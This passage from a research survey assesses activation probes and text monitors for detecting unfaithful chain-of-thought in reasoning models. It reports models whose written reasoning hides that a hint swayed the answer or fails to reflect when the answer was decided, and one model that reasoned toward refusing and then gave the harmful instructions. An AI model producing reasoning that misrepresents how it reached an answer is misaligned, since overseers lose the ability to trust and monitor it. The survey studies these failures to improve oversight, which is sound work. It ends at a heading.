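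The labels and reasoning come from Young's *Lie to Me*. The main model is OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model, on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Six kinds of hint each point to a wrong answer. Logistic regressions on the residual stream gave these AUROCs:

| Target | Before the reasoning | After the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The hint changed the answer | 0.849 | 0.945 |
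| The reasoning acknowledged the hint | 0.767 | 0.892 |

The acknowledgement probe uses only cases in which the hint changed the answer. Before the reasoning is written, it predicts whether the model will acknowledge the hint, with a score of 0.767. Its score of 0.892 after the reasoning is less informative, because any acknowledgement is already in the text. Acknowledgements may also help the influence probe after the reasoning, since they were left in the text.

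These scores are probably too high because each comes from the best of 64 layers, chosen on the same examples used to compute the score. Before the reasoning is written, the influence probe scored 0.849 at its best layer but only 0.749 at layer 36. The 264 test examples also come from only about 44 questions, with six hints each. The author notes that the early probe might be detecting difficult questions, on which models may be easier to sway, but hadn't yet tested this.

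The sample for acknowledgement is unclear. The write-up gives 174 cases from the test questions, but 48.9% of 264 examples is only 129.

In the write-up, a probe trained to predict which answers a hint would change was poor at predicting which chains of thought would acknowledge the hint. Before the reasoning was written, the probe's direction predicted acknowledgement with an AUROC of 0.469, no better than guessing. After the reasoning, the AUROC was 0.600, still far below the 0.892 of a probe trained to predict acknowledgement.

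*Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* also reports that linear directions in the middle-to-late layers of reasoning models encode faithfulness "to some extent."

### Where text monitors fail on hint tests

The same write-up compared the influence probe with two language models that read the reasoning without knowing whether the answer had changed. It reports accuracy at the end of the reasoning for three groups:

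| Group | Probe | Claude 3 Haiku | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not changed by the hint | 63% | 63% | 25% |
| Changed, hint acknowledged | 93% | 82% | about 100% |
| Changed, hint not acknowledged | 88% | 25% | about 100% |

Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, missed most cases in which the text didn't mention the hint. Qwen 3.6 Plus caught them all, but it also flagged three quarters of the answers that the hint hadn't changed. The probe was almost as accurate when the text didn't mention the hint, which is when an overseer would most want help. However, it wrongly flagged 37% of unaffected answers, so using it on ordinary questions where hints rarely matter would leave an overseer with many false alarms to check.

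The write-up reports overall accuracies of about 87% for the probe and 75% for Haiku, with Qwen ahead of the probe. These results don't match this table. Weighting the table's groups by their reported shares gives roughly 77% for the probe, 59% for Haiku and 62% for Qwen. The probe is more accurate than Haiku in both sets of figures, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

On a smaller model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, Haiku did slightly better than the probe, at about 85% against 83%. This model acknowledged the hint in 76.4% of the answers it had changed, compared with 53.2% for the larger one. The author suggests that as models grow, their text may become less informative and their activations more informative. But the smaller model answered MMLU questions and the larger one GPQA questions, so the different datasets could explain the result. Only 20.9% of the smaller model's answers were influenced,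 so a monitor that never flagged anything would have been right 79% of the time.

### Detecting unfaithful explanations after the answer

In Bhan and colleagues' NeuroFaith, the model writes its explanation after giving its answer, so the answer can't depend on the explanation. The probes also have a different target, which is whether the explanation names something the model used. They detect unfaithfulness in a finished explanation rather than predict it before the explanation is written.

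One of their tasks uses two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. A model might answer "Sweden" and explain that Ingmar Bergman directed the film. The researchers used an existing tool, Patchscopes, to translate activations from the question into words, and labelled the explanation faithful if "Bergman" appeared in both those words and the explanation. For a second task, classifying news and legal texts, they removed the direction for each concept named in the explanation and measured whether the probability of the answer fell. They trained the probes only on explanations whose concepts had all passed this test or all failed it, which excludes the mixed and presumably harder cases.

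The labels in the first task depend on how well Patchscopes works. When the models answered correctly, Patchscopes found the correct intermediate name only 48% to 65% of the time. The models may have reached the other answers by a shortcut, such as a direct association between *Persona* and Sweden. Patchscopes may also have missed names that were present, which would mean some faithful explanations are mislabeled.

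The probes used the activation at the last token of the combined question, answer and explanation. Their F1 scores of 61.1% to 74.5% are hard to interpret without a baseline. On balanced data, a detector that labeled every explanation positive would have 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 66.7%. The probes at the lower end of the range may therefore be no better than such a detector.

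### Predicting whether the model will bypass a written step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B-IT had answered correctly in at least three steps, introduced an error into one step, removed the steps after it and let the model continue. In one example, a woman with five apples buys three more, and the edited step changes the three to seven. The model may continue to the correct total of eight without mentioning the error, which Jia and Mu call silent bypass. It may also point out the mistake and correct it, or follow the error and answer 12.

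The results depended strongly on the task:

| Questions | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Followed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning) | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The probes predict how the model will behave in the rest of the text, but only after someone has planted an error. The researchers combined activations from tokens before, at and after the edit, reduced them to 128 dimensions and kept all continuations of a question in the same cross-validation fold. A linear probe at layer 10 distinguished bypass from the other outcomes with 79.4% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85, compared with about 67% accuracy for always answering "bypass". A small neural network at layer 28 predicted whether the model would follow the error with 86.2% accuracy, and the best linear probe for this task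 had an AUROC of 0.78.

These results depend on the quality of the labels. Jia and Mu first labelled continuations with a keyword rule that treated words such as "wait" as signs of self-correction. Some of the planted errors contained these words, so the labels partly reflected which kind of edit the researchers had made. A probe trained on these labels distinguished the three outcomes with 99.9% accuracy. When a language model assigned the labels instead, accuracy on the same activations fell to 75.0%.

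The split between bypass and self-correction depended heavily on how the judge's instructions were worded. Among the continuations that didn't follow the error, the share labelled as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across wordings. The label for whether the model followed the error was much more reliable. Two human annotators agreed on it in all 500 cases they checked, and the study's own label matched theirs in 96.2% of them.

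The bypass probe did worse against human labels. On 198 annotated cases, it was right 66.7% of the time, while always answering "bypass" would have been right 60.6% of the time. The probe beat that baseline by 21 points on MMLU, tied with it on GSM8K and fell 6 points short on BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers attribute the last result to a training sample made up mostly of GSM8K problems.

High accuracy on another model may also be due in large part to uneven classes. For a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, the probe that predicts whether the model follows the error was about 89% accurate. This model followed the error in at most 16.8% of continuations on any dataset, so always answering "no" would be right at least 83% of the time on a representative sample.

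Like Lanham and colleagues' planted errors, bypass doesn't prove that the original reasoning was unfaithful. Jia and Mu accept this and claim only to measure whether the text constrains the answer.

### Predicting harmful responses from the reasoning

Chan and colleagues label whether the response to a harmful request is safe, which doesn't measure influence, acknowledgement or dependence. The study is still relevant to faithfulness because the reasoning can point to a different response from the one the model gives. In one example, the model wrote that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, then gave the requested instructions.

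The researchers used open-weight reasoning models and three sets of harmful requests. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, had the model respond from that point and labelled the response with an automatic judge. The probe is a logistic regression on last-layer activations, reduced to 50 dimensions. With safe responses as the positive class, its F1 scores for the model s1.1-7B were:

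| Method | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesses at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the text | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

Unlike Mirtaheri and Belkin, they also gave text monitors labelled examples. In a smaller test of 60 cases, the probe learned from 100 examples and GPT-4.1 had the same 100 in its prompt. The probe had the highest F1 score. Seven computer science students also did worse than the probe, and those who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. In interviews, they described relying on superficial cues such as the length of the reasoning.

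The probe's advantage is less consistent when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On the StrongReject requests, a text-based harmfulness classifier scored higher than the probe for two distilled DeepSeek models, with 61.1 against 54.2 on one and 53.2 against 52.7 on the other. Some of the probe's lead in F1 may therefore come from a better threshold.

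A text monitor can score poorly even when the reasoning is faithful. The model may still be undecided between refusing and complying at the end of its chain of thought, and if the text accurately reflects that, no reader could reliably predict the response from it.

A probe that Chan and colleagues trained on complete reasoning could also make predictions from partial reasoning. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. A score of 50 is well above the 27 from base-rate guessing on these requests, so much of what the probe uses is available from the request alone. Probes trained specifically to predict later responses did worse than this one, which suggests that the signals for immediate and later responses are largely the same.

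## Decoding the answer before it is written

Some researchers train probes to predict the model's answer rather than whether its reasoning is faithful. If a probe can predict the answer before the reasoning starts or early in it, they often infer that the reasoning is post hoc. Answer probes have some of the highest scores in this field, but inferring faithfulness from them requires several assumptions that high scores don't establish.

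### From an early answer to post hoc reasoning

The argument has four steps:

1. A probe predicts the model's final answer from activations before or early in the reasoning.
2. It can do so because the model has already chosen that answer.
3. The model will keep that answer whatever reasoning it writes.
4. The written reasoning therefore didn't help to produce the answer, so it is post hoc.

A probe that predicts the answer before it is written shows only that the activations contain information about that answer. They may contain clues to where the reasoning is likely to end before the model has chosen an answer, or the model may have an initial preference that its written steps could still overturn. Calling the reasoning unfaithful also requires assuming that the text misrepresents how the model reached its answer, but post hoc reasoning can describe that process accurately.

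*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two properties that are often conflated in this argument. A chain of thought is sufficient if knowing it reduces uncertainty about the answer, and necessary if changing it changes the answer. A model can write reasoning that fits its answer perfectly while taking the answer straight from the prompt. Researchers have to remove or alter the text to find out whether it was necessary.

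### Yes-or-no answers at the end of the prompt

Cox and colleagues tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged whether sentences contained anachronisms, whether conclusions followed from a description of how objects were ordered, whether actions were socially acceptable and whether sentences about sport were plausible. For each task, the researchers fitted difference-of-means probes on 500 examples and tested them on another 500. They randomised whether option A or B meant "yes" and labelled answers by meaning, so a probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

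These are the AUROCs at the colon that ends the prompt, using the best layer for each model and task:

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social norms | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sport | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

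Fourteen of the 20 scores are above 0.9. The researchers seem to have chosen the layers using the test examples. This choice could affect the lower scores, but hardly those near 1.

The probes detect more than the correct answer. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was right on only 67.2% of the anachronism questions when it reasoned. If nearly all of its responses were readable, a detector that recognised only whether a sentence contained an anachronism would predict the model's answers with an AUROC of at most about 0.84. The probe scored 0.988, so it picked up something more specific about how the model treats each sentence. Cox and colleagues think the probes detect general concepts, such as plausibility, that imply an answer in the context of a particular question. When they translated the probe directions into words, they found terms such as "impossible" for the anachronism task.

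They attribute the low scores on logical deduction to the model working out its answer in the text. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy most on that task, by an average of 9.7 percentage points. But it also raised accuracy by 9.4 points on the sport questions, where the probes averaged 0.91, compared with 0.75 on logical deduction. Across models on logical deduction, the pattern is closer to the opposite of what their explanation would lead us to expect. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning, going from 65.4% to 89.6%, and had the highest probe score. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest probe score. It was right only 62% of the time with or without written reasoning, so it may have been partly guessing, and guesses are hard for any probe to predict.

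The researchers also replaced the reasoning with three dots in 50 correct responses for each model and task. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed, which suggests that the models usually didn't need the text. However, Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its sport answers, even though the probe had predicted its answers on that task with an AUROC of 0.956. Qwen 2.5 3B changed none of its logical deduction answers, although the probe's AUROC there was only 0.690. The probe's score alone therefore doesn't establish whether a model can answer without its reasoning.

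In a second test, Cox and colleagues edited the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. On the anachronism task, where every probe scored at least 0.988, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers. They treat whether a model changes its answer as a separate question from whether the answer existed beforehand, and describe the early answer as "held defeasibly". But if a model would follow contrary reasoning, its early answer was not settled in the sense the third step of the argument requires. The model may have kept that answer only because its own reasoning happened to agree with it.

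They also steered models along the probe directions, which tests whether those directions influence the answer rather than just predict it. Nearly all of their evidence comes from models that weren't trained to reason at length. For the one reasoning model they tested, GPT-OSS-20B, the probe scores were considerably lower on every task except anachronisms. They suggest that reasoning models use their chains of thought for more of the computation that determines the answer.

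### Easy recall and hard science questions

Boppana and colleagues studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and followed their answers through the whole chain of thought. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. At many points in each chain, they predicted the final choice among four options in three ways:

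- An attention probe read the activations so far.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning off and made the model choose immediately.
- A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged which answer the first model was leaning towards.

The paper calls reasoning "performative" when the probe or forced answering can identify the answer well before the text reveals it. In one example, the probe was more than 90% confident in the answer to a history question before the reasoning started. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

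On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answering were well above chance from the start, while the text monitor lagged behind. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with low accuracy and improved together. The researchers compared how steeply probe and monitor accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference in slope was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model also showed a sizeable gap on the hard questions.

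Smaller models seemed to depend more on their reasoning. The accuracy of the best MMLU-Redux probe, averaged over all positions in the reasoning, was 55% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, 73% for one with 32 billion and 88% for the full model. The researchers suggest that larger models can recall more of the answers and so have less to work out.

Part of the gap between text and activations comes from the monitor's instructions, which were not to solve the question itself and to reply "N/A" if the text showed no clear leaning. Anyone who knows the answer to an easy recall question can predict what a capable model will say before reading its reasoning, but the monitor wasn't allowed to do this. The gap is therefore good evidence that the text doesn't reveal the answer early, but weaker evidence that the activations contain a decision, because the probe may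 be using information that makes the answer predictable from the question. Forced answering adds support for a decision, since it shows that the model can often produce the answer at that point.

The researchers also looked at moments when the model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux responses, these occurred in 2.0% of steps when the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, and in 4.5% of steps otherwise. This suggests that such moments often accompany real uncertainty, but it is weaker than the abstract's statement that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. Individual moments also did not reliably coincide with such shifts.

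If a probe can read the answer early, a system can save computation by stopping the reasoning and using the probe's prediction. The paper reports using up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. In an online summary, Boppana and colleagues give somewhat different figures for DeepSeek-R1 at a 95% confidence threshold: savings of 67.7% and 33.4%, with 96.7% and 100.8% of the original accuracy. They add that they don't mean "performative" to imply deception, and that it may be rational for a model to keep reasoning if only accuracy counts.

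Successful early stopping shows that the rest of the text was usually unnecessary for reaching the same answer, but not that the model would have kept that answer if the rest had supported a different one.

### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* looks for the sentence at which a model settles on an answer. The method cuts the chain of thought after each sentence, makes the model answer, and records pᵢ, the model's confidence in its preferred answer after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. If confidence starts at 0.20 and is 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.92 after sentences one to four, the boundary is the third sentence.

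Every chain of thought has a largest increase, but in GPT-OSS-20B it was typically 4.6 times the next largest, which suggests a fairly abrupt change. The boundary's position depended mostly on the model. Gemma 4 reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Boppana and colleagues instead emphasize the difficulty of the task.

The study kept a chain of thought only if the model was wrong without it and it raised the model's confidence in the right answer by at least 0.5. Because of this selection, the results can't show how often a model decides before it starts to reason, but they do show that reasoning can produce an answer and then continue after the answer can be decoded. Before the boundary, models often became confident in a different answer and later abandoned it.

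To compare the text on either side of the boundary, the researchers changed random numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition maths problems:

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly mattered more, but the comparison is uneven because the model still had the intact earlier reasoning when the later numbers were changed. Even then, changing half of the later numbers altered 28% of the answers. The later text therefore has some effect on the result, although the paper calls it "epiphenomenal", meaning that it has none. The paper cautions that this text may have other uses and that forcing an answer pushes a model to commit when it might have kept deliberating.

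Cutting a chain of thought at every sentence takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained attention probes to classify each step as containing no guess, a temporary guess or the final one. On held-out maths problems, the probes detected the boundary within two steps in 92% of GPT-OSS-20B's chains of thought and 62% of Gemma 4's. Stopping early saved the most tokens on those problems with Gemma 4, 55%, but its probe fired too early in 16% of cases. With GPT-OSS-20B, stopping at the first "final guess" prediction saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of the accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% and kept 98%.

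Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found that the answer often becomes readable in a model's activations at a different time from when the text states it. They applied the model's own output layer to intermediate activations to measure the probability of the correct answer, and counted a probability above 0.3 as commitment. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, whether the model had committed matched whether the text had reached the answer on only 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they flagged, the model kept writing while the probability hardly moved. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

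Li and colleagues also found that the match in timing tended to be worse where reasoning improved accuracy more. One would expect the opposite if a mismatch meant that the reasoning was only for show. A model can evidently benefit from its reasoning even when the text doesn't accurately reflect when the answer became available.

### The final answer or the next name

When a model weighs several candidates by name, its activation just before each name must contain the information needed to write that name. A probe might therefore seem to detect a decision when it has only detected the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by fitting the same type of probe to two targets at the same token, the candidate the model names next and the model's final answer.

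Their main task consists of synthetic puzzles with several named candidates. They used only correct solutions and took the activation just before the model first named a wrong candidate, as long as it hadn't yet named the right one. Their probe is a small matching function. It scores candidate k as (Ux)·(Vaₖ), where x is the activation, aₖ is a vector for the candidate, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce each vector to four numbers. The accuracies were:

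| Model | Next name | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.966 | 0.234 | 0.221 | 0.186 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.244 | 0.240 | 0.192 |

Chance is higher for the next name because that name is never the right answer here, so a probe could improve its guesses by ruling the right answer out. The gap between the two targets, after subtracting chance, is about 0.70 for Qwen and 0.58 for Llama. Qwen's gap was similar at several earlier layers, so it isn't specific to the last layer, where the model prepares its next token.

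The probe did decode the final answer when the model was about to write it. In Qwen's solutions, accuracy was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before. To check that the probe could have found an earlier signal, Han and colleagues added an artificial one to Qwen's activations before the wrong names. With this signal at a tenth of its full strength, accuracy rose to 0.317. The model might still have encoded its answer in a form this probe couldn't detect.

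These puzzles are hard to answer without reasoning. Llama did no better than chance when asked for the answer directly, and the probe found no answer at the end of Qwen's prompt, so a probe should not be able to read the final answer early in the text. The test shows how an answer probe can mislead late in the text, but it provides little evidence about easy questions whose answers the model can recall.

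On such questions, the result reversed. Han and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on MMLU with thinking mode on and, like Boppana and colleagues, applied an attention probe to all the text so far. They examined positions where the next option letter the model mentioned differed from its final answer. The probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common letter by 0.628 when predicting the final answer and by 0.230 when predicting the next mention. The sizes of these gains aren't directly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a response while the next mention keeps changing.

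Further analysis suggests that the probe detected a real signal of the model's own answer. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one only 11.5% of the time. It also performed well even when the text had not yet mentioned any option letter. These analyses weren't planned in advance, but they make it unlikely that the probe succeeded just because the model was about to write its answer or knew the correct one.

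The cause of the reversal is unclear because the model, task, token positions and probe all differed. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the model from that of the task by running both Qwen models on both tasks, but the probes for the next name didn't train reliably on the puzzles. They recommend that anyone who probes for the answer just before a candidate's name also report how well a probe can read the next name there. This concern applies less to Cox and colleagues' probes, which read the end of the prompt, where the next token begins an explanation.

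### Why an early answer may still depend on the steps

A probe can also predict an answer that the model hasn't reached yet. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally common. It starts with an initial guess that is right 90% of the time, then works through steps that always lead to the right answer. A probe that detects only the guess would predict the final answer with an AUROC of 0.9, even though the steps determined every answer and changed the guess in 10% of cases.

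Another model might start with the same tentative answer and write its reasoning only to justify it, with random sampling switching 10% of its answers. The probe's AUROC would again be 0.9, even though the reasoning is essential in the first model and post hoc in the second. Changing the reasoning steps and checking whether the answer changes accordingly would distinguish the two models.

Some early signals look more like guesses than decisions. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small non-linear probes on 12 tasks. On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the answer was partly readable from the first few tokens. Another task asks whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In a model the researchers had trained on these tasks, the probe's score stayed near chance (0.5) while the model counted, then jumped to 0.97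 after the last digit.

However, on almost all tasks this early prediction was less accurate than the model's answer without reasoning, and the gap was larger when the model reasoned first. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a coarse impression of the answer rather than a plan worked out in advance. The probe may have missed some information in the activations, so the comparison doesn't rule out a more precise early answer.

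A model that can give the exact answer at the start may still give a wrong one if its written reasoning leads there. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tested addition on two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from an earlier stage of training and one from a later stage. Without reasoning, the earlier version solved 99 of 100 sums and the later one solved 98. On ten sums that both could solve this way, the earlier version had written reasoning that led to a wrong answer. Dalton gave both versions this reasoning up to the point where the answer would appear. The earlier version repeated the wrong answer in all ten cases and the later one in seven.

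Ten cases is a small sample, and all of them were mistakes made by the earlier version. Still, both versions could have answered correctly right away, and the written steps led them to a different answer. A researcher who saw only that the right answer was available before the reasoning would usually have inferred that the written steps didn't matter.

Dalton also interrupted the reasoning partway through. Two thirds of the way through the written steps, accuracy on the 100 sums was only 17% to 22%, far below the models' accuracy with no reasoning. In a separate test on longer sums, at most 18.8% of the chains of thought had reached the correct answer by the halfway point and kept it at every later check. The interruption may have prompted the models to give a partial result, so the drop doesn't prove that they had lost the answer, but it is a reason to test whether an early answer persists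 before calling it settled. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) draws the same distinction for models that reason in internal vectors instead of text, where the correct answer can be readable early even though the model could still change it.

Linear probes can also miss answers that a model can already give. At the end of the prompt, Dalton's probes predicted the digits of the sum with about 23% accuracy, slightly worse than the 25% from always guessing the most common digit. Yet the models could state nearly all of the shorter sums immediately. Producing an answer takes further computation in later layers and, for a longer number, over several tokens. A researcher relying on the probe alone would have concluded that the models needed to reason before answering.

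## Other properties that can produce a high score

A probe can score well on a faithfulness label by detecting a confound, which is another property correlated with the label, instead of faithfulness itself. For example, if a model follows hints mainly on hard questions, a probe that detects hard questions will partly predict which answers a hint changed. Testing on held-out questions doesn't expose the problem if question difficulty and changed answers are correlated there too.

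A probe can pick up a confound even when the activation also encodes the property of interest. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 in unfaithful cases and −1 in faithful ones, and another entry is 1 for hard questions and −1 for easy ones. If every unfaithful case in the training data involves a hard question and every faithful case an easy one, the weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) give identical scores on that data. A fitting procedure that penalises ‖w‖² will favour the second, because its ‖w‖² is 0.5 rather than 1. The resulting probe gives faithful reasoning about a hard question a score of 0, halfway between the two classes.

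### Question difficulty

A model's activation at the last token of a question, before it has generated anything, contains information about whether it will answer correctly. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted difference-of-means probes at that token for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On held-out trivia questions, the probes predicted correct answers with AUROCs between 0.734 and 0.826. About 160 training examples were enough for robust performance, so a probe trained on even a small faithfulness dataset could learn to detect difficulty.

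Much of this information is also in the text of the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a second classifier on embeddings of the questions from a separate model. It did better than the probe on held-out trivia for five of the six models, but usually did worse on other kinds of factual question. The probes trained on trivia were close to chance on GSM8K maths problems, with AUROCs from 0.499 to 0.601. Difficulty could still be a confound in maths, because probes trained and tested on the same dataset generally did reasonably well.

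To test for this confound, researchers can run the model on the question without the hint or the chain of thought, and fit a separate probe to those activations. These activations contain nothing about the hint, so whatever the probe predicts must come from the question. If a model is easier to sway when it is uncertain, its uncertainty helps predict which questions an overseer should rerun without the hint, so a good score could still be useful. But the probe would be detecting susceptibility to hints rather than the influence of a particular hint.

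As a stricter control, researchers can calculate the AUROC using only pairs of hinted versions of the same question, one motivated and one aligned. A question-only probe gives every version the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Difficulty is a particular concern in the hint data of Angdembay and colleagues. Their faithful examples come from problems the model solved without a hint, and their unfaithful ones from problems it first got wrong. The two classes therefore have no problems in common, which also rules out comparisons within one question. The researchers reported these AUROCs for the maths problems:

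| What the classifier used | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations after the question and chain of thought | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| Activations after the question only | 0.646 | 0.664 |
| Simple surface features of the text | 0.626 | 0.703 |
| Learned text classifier | 0.611 | 0.751 |

The probe on the full text beats the best alternative by 0.106 for Llama and 0.084 for Qwen. But the question-only probe achieves more than half of the full-text probe's improvement over guessing for Llama, and the text classifier achieves three quarters of it for Qwen. A reader who saw only the top row would greatly overestimate what the probe had found in the chain of thought. The full-text probe's lead for Qwen is also uncertain because only 70 of the Qwen examples were unfaithful.

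The probes' AUROCs rose to 0.818 for Llama and 0.837 for Qwen when Angdembay and colleagues kept only the unfaithful examples whose problems the model had failed on two further attempts. They think this is consistent with cleaner labels, since the remaining changes are less likely to come from random sampling. But these problems are probably also harder, which would make the classes easier to separate by difficulty. Fitting the question-only probe to the same subset would help distinguish the two explanations.

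### Correct hints and correct answers

In the hint test, a probe might separate motivated from aligned cases by detecting whether the hint is correct. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the problem.

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly without a hint. Each question has four options, and researchers write one hinted prompt for every option, so 100 questions give 400 prompts. The model keeps its answer whenever the hint agrees with it. It follows half of the other hints, whether they are right or wrong. The cases in which its answer matches the hint are then:

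| Answer without the hint | Hinted option | Aligned | Motivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | 70 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 105 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 30 |

The hint is correct in 70% of the aligned cases but only 10% of the motivated ones, so a detector can score well without any information about how the hint affected the model. If it outputs 1 when the hinted option is wrong and 0 when it is correct, it gives 1 to 90% of motivated cases and 0 to 70% of aligned ones. Its AUROC is then (0.90 + 0.70)/2 = 0.80, counting ties as half.

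The figure doesn't depend on how often the model follows hints, provided it follows correct and wrong ones equally often. With accuracy a and k options, the detector's AUROC is

½ × [1 + a − (1 − a)/(k − 1)].

With four options, this gives an AUROC of 0.67 at 50% accuracy and 0.93 at 90%, so the confound grows as models improve. If the model with 70% accuracy followed correct hints at three times the rate of wrong ones, the AUROC would fall to 0.725.

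Comparing cases only within the same question doesn't solve this problem. When the model's own answer is right, the aligned hint is correct and every motivated hint is wrong, so the detector orders every pair correctly and its AUROC is 1. When the model's own answer is wrong, the AUROC is 1/3. The weighted average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3, which is again 0.80.

Controlling only for the hint's correctness leaves question difficulty as a confound. Among correct hints, every aligned case comes from a question the model gets right unaided and every motivated case from one it gets wrong, so a probe for difficulty would separate the two classes perfectly. A comparison that holds both properties fixed can use only the 60 of 250 cases in the last row of the table, because no other row contains both classes. Even in that row, the aligned hint names the wrong option that the model prefers, so a probe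 might detect how tempting the hinted option is.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also hint each option once, and they note that models may process correct hints differently from misleading ones. The 0.80 isn't an estimate for their data, because accuracy and rates of following hints vary between their models and datasets. Reporting their probes' scores separately for each row of such a table would show how much this confound matters.

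Using only wrong hints avoids part of the problem but requires a reliable answer key. Young notes that a few options marked wrong in the key are right, so a model may switch to one of them through legitimate reasoning. This slightly inflates the measured influence of the hints.

Human labels require a similar control for whether the model's answer is right. In FaithCoT-Bench, most chains of thought that annotators called unfaithful ended in wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues therefore scored right and wrong answers separately, so that a detector couldn't raise its score in either group by recognizing wrong answers. As a judge, GPT-4o-mini had an AUROC of 0.782 overall, 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. The overall figure overstates the judge's performance on wrong answers, where an overseer is likely to need the judge most.

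On wrong answers, Llama's probe had an AUROC of 0.67, while the learned text classifier scored 0.446 and 0.474, no better than guessing. The probe's scores were also almost uncorrelated with the judge's (a rank correlation of 0.05), and combining the two did modestly better than the judge alone. This is some of the better evidence that a probe can add to what text monitors find, because neither correctness nor the tested text features explain the probe's performance. However, the evidence comes from 144 chains of thought by one model.

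### Hint wording

Mirtaheri and Belkin train a separate probe for each kind of hint, which stops a probe from scoring well just by recognising the kind. Researchers can also leave one wording or kind of hint out of the training data and test the probe on it.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) applies this control to probes for what a user means by a request. In each round, the researchers held out one phrasing and trained on the rest. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order. On the held-out phrasings, this classifier scored 0.48, about chance. The probe scored well above both that baseline and the level expected from shuffled labels, so shared vocabulary can't explain its success. A text classifier that recognised synonyms and word order would be a harder baseline.

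In a second design, every prompt contained a request, and only the content of the request differed. The probe scored between 0.90 and 1.00 across four models and outscored bag-of-words by 0.25 to 0.30 in each. But bag-of-words now reached 0.69, so a text baseline from one design can't be assumed to hold in another.

Angdembay and colleagues replaced the user's tentative suggestion with an impersonal note that the answer key listed a certain answer, then rebuilt the dataset and trained new probes. These probes scored 0.731 for Llama and 0.824 for Qwen, close to the earlier results. But for Llama, the score from surface features rose from 0.626 to 0.704, cutting the probe's lead from 0.126 to 0.027. The hint wasn't in the text that the probes or baselines used, so its wording must have affected which answers changed or how the model wrote its reasoning.

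### Dataset format

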